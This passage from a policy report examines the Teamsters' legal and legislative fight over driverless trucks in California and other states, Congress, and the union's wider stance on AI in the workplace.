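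A judge who finds procedural errors in the truck rules could leave them in force while regulators correct the errors. A state appeals court did this in 2013 with California's low-carbon fuel standard. The same year, the California Supreme Court struck down a tax rule for oil refineries because the agency had not properly assessed its economic effects. The appeals court's approach would give the Teamsters their study and let Aurora and Kodiak keep testing in the meantime.

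The DMV, the finance department and Newsom's office declined to comment when the union sued. News outlets had reported no hearing or ruling by early December 2026.

### How many jobs are at risk

According to the complaint, as Riquelmy reported it, driverless trucks could eventually put more than 200,000 employed truckers in California out of work. That is roughly the number of heavy-truck drivers on company payrolls in the state, according to federal employment surveys. Adding a similar number of self-employed drivers gives the 400,000 in news reports about the suit. Both figures count current drivers, so they would match job losses only if every one of those jobs disappeared.

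Earlier figures from the labor movement varied widely. In January 2023, Lindsay Dougherty, a Teamsters vice president, said California had 500,000 commercial truck drivers (Fortune, 2023). That September, Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate 250,000 jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023).

Independent estimates are much lower. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who has worked as a trucker, estimated in 2018 that automation put about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk nationwide. The economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco later estimated 300,000 to 400,000. California has about a tenth of the country's heavy-truck drivers, so its proportional share would be roughly 30,000 to 40,000 jobs. That is at most a fifth of the union's lower figure, though the loss would still be severe for those drivers.

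These studies assumed that computers would take over highway driving while people continued to drive in cities and handle deliveries. They predate driverless trucks hauling commercial freight, and better systems could automate many of the jobs they treated as safe. California's 2026 rules bar driverless trucks from some of that work for now, including fuel deliveries and household moves. The DMV could later remove those limits without the legislature's approval.

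Trucking companies reply that they already struggle to find enough drivers. William Hall, who owns one at the Port of Oakland, said in ABC7 News' *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* that their biggest problem is usually finding drivers, keeping them and keeping them out of accidents. A shortage would soften the effect of automation, since driverless trucks could fill vacant jobs first. But companies that can't keep drivers may be offering poor pay or conditions. Driverless trucks would reduce the pressure to improve either, so drivers could lose bargaining power well before they lost their jobs.

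A lawyer interviewed in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* saw "a lot of pent-up energy" among the driverless truck companies but did not expect a rush into California. Retirements could absorb much of the job loss if the shift to driverless trucks takes 20 years, but not if it takes five. Slow growth would make the rules less threatening to Teamsters members, but it would also weaken the union's lawsuit, which depends on large investments in the first year.

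### What Becerra promised

The union's best chance of changing the rules may be with the next governor. By March 2026, union leaders were pressing the Democratic candidates to break with Newsom on driverless trucks, and several candidates signaled that they would slow the technology down, according to *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). One of them, the billionaire Tom Steyer, said of requiring human operators for delivery vehicles, "I think that we're going to have to."

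Xavier Becerra, a former US health secretary, wrote on March 4, "Trucks still need drivers," and added that driverless trucks "must take a backseat to jobs and safety". In its August announcement of the lawsuit, the union said that Becerra had committed to reversing the DMV's rules if elected. He did not mention repeal in his March post, which he wrote almost eight weeks before the DMV adopted the rules. The evidence for that specific promise is therefore the union's account, although the promise fits what he wrote.

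Becerra won the election on November 3, 2026, and takes office on January 4, 2027. He can then appoint a new DMV director, but repealing the rules would require a new rulemaking, with public notice, a comment period and reasons for abandoning conclusions the department reached in April. The current rules took a year to go from formal proposal to adoption. The state could move faster with an emergency regulation, but only if it showed that waiting would cause serious harm.

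The union's own estimate that opening California to autonomous trucks has an impact of $576 million could slow a repeal. If that figure is right, the impact of closing the state again could easily exceed $50 million, and the DMV would need the same kind of study it is accused of skipping. Aurora or Kodiak could sue if it did not prepare one. A narrower amendment that kept testing with a human safety operator but removed the two driverless permits would be easier to defend and closer to what the Teamsters wanted in 2023.

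A new bill would take longer, but unlike a DMV rule, it would bind later governors unless the legislature repealed it. If the legislature passed a human-operator mandate in 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, or sooner with a two-thirds vote. AB 316 passed with far more than two-thirds, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Becerra's signature would remove that obstacle. The union has said it prefers this route, though Congress could still override a state law.

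Settling the lawsuit could bring the quickest result. The DMV could agree to do the study and hold off on driverless permits until it was finished, or the two sides could ask the judge to send the rules back. But a settlement cannot replace the public process for writing new rules, and the truck companies could ask to join the case and oppose the settlement. If Becerra's administration and the Teamsters negotiated the end of the rules in private, the companies could complain about closed doors, as the union did in April.

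## Other states, Congress and AI policy beyond trucks

The Teamsters took their proposal to other states while Newsom was vetoing it in California. In May 2025 the union said it was also seeking human-operator laws in Colorado, Delaware, Nevada, Oregon and Texas (Teamsters, 2025). It had already backed a bill in New York and was campaigning for one in Massachusetts, O'Brien's home state. The union needs new laws because most states already allow driverless vehicles. In 2024, the trade publication Trucking Dive reported that Aurora had counted 24 states that expressly allowed them and 16 more that did so implicitly.

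| State | Bill | Year | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | HB 25-1122 | 2025 | A licensed commercial driver in autonomous commercial vehicles, except light-duty ones | Vetoed |
| Colorado | HB 26-1286 | 2026 | Much the same, until September 2031 | Vetoed |
| Delaware | SB 258 | 2024 | A human safety operator from 10,001 pounds | Passed the Senate, died in the House |
| Delaware | SB 46 | 2025 | A human safety operator in autonomous tractor-trailers | Passed the Senate, cleared a House committee in May 2025 |
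| Massachusetts | S.2393 and H.3669 | 2025 | A human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle carrying goods or passengers | Still pending in February 2026 |
| New York | S.7758, then S.7956 | 2023, 2025 | A licensed person aboard from 10,001 pounds | In committee from May 2025, with no recorded vote |
| Kentucky | HB 7 (Teamsters opposed) | 2024 | A human driver above 62,000 pounds until July 31, 2026 | Became law over a veto |

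Kentucky's requirement is the only one in the table that became law, and the Teamsters fought the bill that contained it because the bill opened the state to driverless vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025) said the union had had "limited success" with these bills around the country, which overstated its record.

Texas matters most because most early driverless freight runs there. In 2025 its legislature passed a law that requires companies to get state authorization before running commercial vehicles without a driver, but the law does not require a person aboard.

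### Colorado's two vetoes

The union came closest in Colorado. The bill, *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025), would have required someone with a commercial driver's license to ride in the vehicle, monitor its driving and intervene if necessary. That person could sit anywhere in the cab unless the truck was carrying hazardous materials. The fine would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each offense, reaching $512,000 for the tenth. The House passed the bill 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed it on May 29.

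Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026) traces the second Colorado bill to California's AB 316 and AB 2286. The bills are similar, but Colorado's mandate was narrower. It applied to vehicles above about 26,000 pounds, which would have excluded most of UPS's delivery vans. Unlike the California bills, the 2026 version also had an end date. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), the chief of the state patrol would have reported on safety by November 2030, and the mandate would have lapsed in September 2031 unless legislators renewed it.

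The sponsors, two from each party, also tried to avoid a veto. An early text from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) would have referred the mandate to voters as a ballot question, which a Colorado governor can't veto. The bill that passed no longer had this provision. House support grew to 59 to 4, and the Senate vote was again 27 to 8. Polis vetoed the bill on May 28, 2026.

Both bills had more than the two-thirds support needed to override a veto. But the Senate passed each of them the day before the annual session ended, and Polis vetoed them after lawmakers had gone home. The 2026 bill had spent seven weeks in the House Appropriations Committee, although putting it into effect required only $14,357. An earlier vote would have given the legislature a chance to override. It might not have used that chance, since California's legislature had similar margins for AB 316 and let the override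 deadline pass.

Polis argued in 2025 that the bill would be a "first-in-the-nation prohibition" on testing and operating autonomous commercial vehicles, according to TSS Colorado's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation*. He was wrong, because California still banned heavy autonomous vehicles altogether, Kentucky already required a driver in the heaviest ones, and the Colorado bill would have allowed testing with a licensed driver aboard. His better argument was that Colorado already had a task force to judge whether such vehicles were safe, and the bill would have taken that decision away from it. In 2026 he again cited human error as the leading cause of crashes, as Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026) reported. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry*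 (2026) counted the veto among at least five that year in which he sided with the technology industry.

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026), the industry's trade group, made a fuller economic case in a letter to a Colorado Senate committee, citing a federally funded study of automation in long-haul trucking. The study projected $111 billion in investment, an average of 26,400 to 35,100 more jobs a year across the economy, and at least $200 a year in extra earnings per worker. These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that driverless trucks would make the country poorer, but they don't address the Teamsters' main worry, because the workforce as a whole can gain while truck drivers lose heavily. The association also cited 145 million autonomous miles on public roads, but its members run robotaxis as well as trucks, so the total is weak evidence of how safely an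 80,000-pound vehicle drives itself.

### Kentucky, where the union had the governor

In Kentucky the union faced bills to allow driverless vehicles. Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, vetoed one in 2023, and the Republican legislature let the veto stand. A year later, Representative Josh Bray brought the idea back as House Bill 7, with a temporary requirement for trucks as the main change. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to autonomous vehicles* (2024) required a qualified human driver in any fully autonomous vehicle with a declared weight above 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026. Bray told Louisville Public Media (2024) that he thought even this was unnecessary.

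Beshear vetoed the second bill too. He wanted careful study and a long testing period with a licensed person at the wheel, and he objected that the bill did not require one for passenger cars. Fred Zuckerman, the union's general secretary-treasurer, said Beshear had "made the right call", according to the Northern Kentucky Tribune's *Teamsters laud Gov. Behears’ veto of legislation to allow driverless trucks*. This time the legislature overrode the veto, by 58 to 40 in the House and 21 to 15 in the Senate, as Truck Drivers US's *Veto of autonomous vehicle bill overridden in Kentucky* reported. Kentucky requires only a majority of each chamber's members to override a veto, and neither vote would have been enough in Colorado or California.

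The law therefore gave the Teamsters a version of what they wanted for two years on most fully loaded tractor-trailers. A later proposal in the Kentucky General Assembly would have moved the end date from 2026 to 2031. The industry association wrote in its May 2026 letter to Colorado that no state allowing driverless vehicles required a person to stay aboard, but Kentucky's requirement still had more than two months to run.

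### Smaller mandates in Delaware, a larger one in Massachusetts

The Delaware Senate passed a mandate in 2024 with California's threshold of 10,001 pounds, according to Plural Policy's *SB 258* (2024). The bill died when the session ended on June 30, just over two weeks later. The next version, the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 46* (2025), covered only vehicles that require the license for driving a tractor-trailer. LegiPlex's *Delaware Senate Bill SB46* (2025) lists fines from $1,000 to $7,500. The sponsors dropped delivery vans and box trucks, presumably to make the bill easier to pass, but the state constitution still required a two-thirds vote.

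The union has made less progress with a broader bill in New York. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7758* (2023) would have required any autonomous vehicle rated at 10,001 pounds or more to carry a person licensed for that class of vehicle. The Teamsters (2024) said the bill would protect hundreds of thousands of jobs in the state. The bill's successor went to the Senate's transportation committee in May 2025, and Plural Policy's *Requires human safety operators for certain autonomous vehicles* (2025) shows no votes on it.

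The Massachusetts proposal is the broadest because it has no weight threshold. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025) would require a human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle carrying passengers or goods, including robotaxis and small delivery vans. The state police union and the Massachusetts AFL-CIO joined the Teamsters in promoting it at the State House, according to the Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025).

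Much of the Massachusetts campaign is about Waymo. At a June 2025 rally, an Uber driver described rushing to the emergency room with a passenger who had a metal object in his neck, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). Steve South of Teamsters Local 25 said, "You cannot teach empathy or instinct to an autonomous vehicle." This argument for human drivers is stronger for taxis than for freight trucks, which carry no passengers.

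Boston city councilors proposed a robotaxi ordinance that would keep driverless cars off the city's streets until a study of their effect on drivers' jobs was complete, and then require them to have a human safety operator, according to Claims Journal (2025). An advisory board with seats for the Teamsters and three other labor groups would recommend whether to allow the cars, a feature that Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, highlighted in a critical article. The Teamsters (2025) rallied for the ordinance outside city hall that October, but the councilor in charge said it needed more work before a vote. The Minneapolis council passed a similar rule, but the mayor vetoed it, and a 7–5 vote in October 2026 fell short of an override, as CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reported.

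Organized labor won a concession in Massachusetts in the spring of 2026, when Governor Maura Healey's administration dropped a plan to legalize driverless ride services through an economic development bill. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives most of the credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers and has campaigned alongside the Teamsters. Unions can get much of what they want by blocking legislation in states that have not yet opened their roads to driverless vehicles, but they have to pass a bill in states such as Colorado and Texas that already have.

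### What Congress could do to state mandates

A federal mandate would spare the Teamsters these separate fights and cover interstate freight nationwide. O'Brien has called on the federal government to require a safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. At the union's June 2026 convention, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, endorsed the Teamsters' position that Congress should bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers. Axios, which obtained a copy of the speech, reported in *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* that Hawley also said workers needed "rights over AI in the workplace". His support gives the union an important Republican ally, but it doesn't mean a bill could pass both chambers.

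The leading bills in Congress would permit driverless trucks instead of requiring human operators. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025. It would allow trucks at Level 4 or above to carry freight between states with nobody aboard, and would exempt them from federal rules that only make sense for human drivers, such as limits on working hours. It would also preempt conflicting state laws, most clearly human-operator mandates, so the Teamsters' state bills would apply to little beyond trips within a single state.

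The SELF DRIVE Act is less direct. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, has promoted versions of it for years, and the latest would limit what states can regulate and make manufacturers prepare a safety case for their driving systems. Federal law has traditionally governed how vehicles are built and perform, and left driver licensing to the states. A mandate could fall into either category. A manufacturer would argue that it dictates how an automated vehicle must work, and a state would argue that it decides who must be in charge of a truck on its roads.

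Under Hoffa, the Teamsters persuaded lawmakers to leave vehicles above 10,000 pounds out of an earlier SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in 2017. The Senate never passed a companion bill, but the exclusion remains one of the union's more concrete successes in Congress on autonomous vehicles.

Neither of the current bills had become law by August 2026. That month, Chenoweth (2026) wrote in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states were setting the rules in the absence of federal regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

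Even without a new federal law, a state mandate for a person in the cab could be challenged in court. A 1994 federal law bars states from regulating the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, with an exception for safety. A carrier could argue that a mandate raises its costs, changes its service and exists mainly to save jobs. The Teamsters therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to present their bills as safety measures. The evidence on whether a person in the cab prevents crashes is weak, and the safety exception makes that a bigger problem for them.

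### The ten-year ban and AI at work

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The ban covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it could have blocked state laws requiring human operators in trucks, along with state limits on software used to hire, monitor or fire workers.

O'Brien wrote to senators in June asking them to remove the ban. He argued that it was a giveaway to large technology companies and would leave them unaccountable, because states would lose the power to protect workers and the public while Congress had put nothing in place of state protections. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. State attorneys general, governors of both parties and child-safety groups had also opposed it, so it is hard to say how much his letter mattered.

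The idea returned in December 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers for a proposal to preempt them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but this one put the White House at odds with the Teamsters on the question O'Brien had raised in June.

The union has focused much of its work on workplace AI on warehouses, where software can set the pace of work and flag people who fall behind. It has endorsed the federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which would make employers disclose their quotas and would ban quotas that keep workers from taking breaks. New York passed a similar law in 2022 with the Teamsters' support. Such laws let workers see the targets they have to meet and object to them, but companies can still use algorithms to manage people.

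Teamsters Canada has published the union's more detailed position on hiring, surveillance and discipline. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts AI as a tool that can help workers if governments, employers and unions control its use. The paper's examples of benefits include better cancer diagnosis and chatbots that tell union members their rights. It also warns that employers could use AI to watch workers who are trying to organize, to speed up work without raising pay, or to choose job applicants by biased criteria. It cites Amazon, which scrapped a hiring algorithm in 2018 after the algorithm learned to reject women.

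The paper's best example is a Montreal garbage company that put cameras in its trucks in 2025, facing both the road and the driver, and promised that they would improve safety. The system soon began sending the employer daily reports on drivers' behavior. Drivers complained of stress from the constant alerts and said they had lost bonus pay. AI made their jobs worse without replacing anyone. A human-operator mandate would not help them, and might even encourage such monitoring if companies had to show that their operators were paying attention.

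Teamsters Canada wants to deal with these problems mainly through bargaining. It suggests contract language that limits the use of AI for surveillance and discipline, requires a human to review automated decisions, allows inspection of "black box" systems and guarantees workers against job loss. It also wants binding federal regulation. Its claim that Canada has no binding laws on AI goes too far, though it is closer to the truth for federal law. Quebec regulates some automated decisions, and Ontario requires many employers to disclose in job postings any use of AI to screen applicants.

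The difference from the American campaign is clearest on driverless trucks. In May 2025 the port of Prince Rupert in British Columbia began testing self-driving trucks without consulting its drivers. The Canadian Teamsters demanded "a seat at the table" to help plan for more traffic, but in the paper they did not demand a law requiring a person in every cab. The two approaches may differ less in principle than they seem to, because a port is a small, enclosed workplace where a union can bargain with the people in charge, while the American union is also trying to restrain non-union carriers on public highways.

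The American union is also more doubtful that the technology will work. An article in *The Teamster Magazine* (2026) predicted that AI would not match the human mind even within 20 years. It said that neither Aurora nor Kodiak had brought a fully driverless product to market or built a truck that could operate in the rain or at night. This was already out of date when the article appeared, because Kodiak's driverless trucks were hauling sand in West Texas and Aurora had announced night runs in the summer of 2025. The article argued more convincingly that employers can use the threat of automation to win concessions from a union long before the trucks are ready.

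### Friends in both parties

O'Brien once backed Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont. In 2024 he spoke at the Republican National Convention. The union endorsed neither presidential candidate that year, though many of its local and regional bodies endorsed Kamala Harris. He has since grown closer to Trump. Democrats still court him, and Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ro Khanna spoke at the same 2026 convention as Hawley.

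The Teamsters defend this approach in the same magazine. They argue that labor gave Democrats votes and money for decades and got no lasting reform of labor law in return. Companies, they say, donate to both parties and keep their influence whoever wins, while a union that always supports one party gives neither a reason to meet its demands. In 2024 the Teamsters gave equal amounts to the two parties' convention funds. They cite Hawley as proof that the strategy works, because he once supported "right to work" laws, which weaken unions, but now sponsors bills the union wants.

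The best evidence for this view is the Faster Labor Contracts Act, which would stop employers from dragging out negotiations with new unions. It passed the House in June 2026, and Hawley is a leading supporter in the Senate. The union has gained much less on AI and driverless vehicles, where it has Hawley's endorsement but no federal mandate. Trump's transportation department has even made driverless trucks easier to run by letting them use flashing beacons in place of warning triangles.

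Critics inside the union object to what O'Brien gave in exchange. John Palmer, then a Teamsters vice president, called it unconscionable for a labor leader to lend legitimacy to Trump and a party that he said had done nothing for workers. Hooker made a similar criticism in his 2026 campaign for union president but won few delegates. Other labor leaders have taken their case against AI to Sanders, and the heads of the AFL-CIO, the auto workers' union and a large teachers' union joined him in denouncing "AI oligarchs". Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centers, a much broader demand than requiring a driver in every truck.

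Free-market critics care less about O'Brien's allies than about his aims. The R Street Institute, for example, calls the union's new course "obstructionist".

The state votes partly support O'Brien's distrust of party loyalty. Two Democratic governors, Newsom and Polis, vetoed four human-operator bills between them, and Republicans helped write both Colorado bills. But Kentucky's Republican legislature overrode a Democratic governor who had sided with the union, and Republicans wrote the federal bills that would preempt state mandates. Hawley is an exception in his party on driverless trucks, and the Teamsters would need many more Republicans like him to pass a mandate in Congress.
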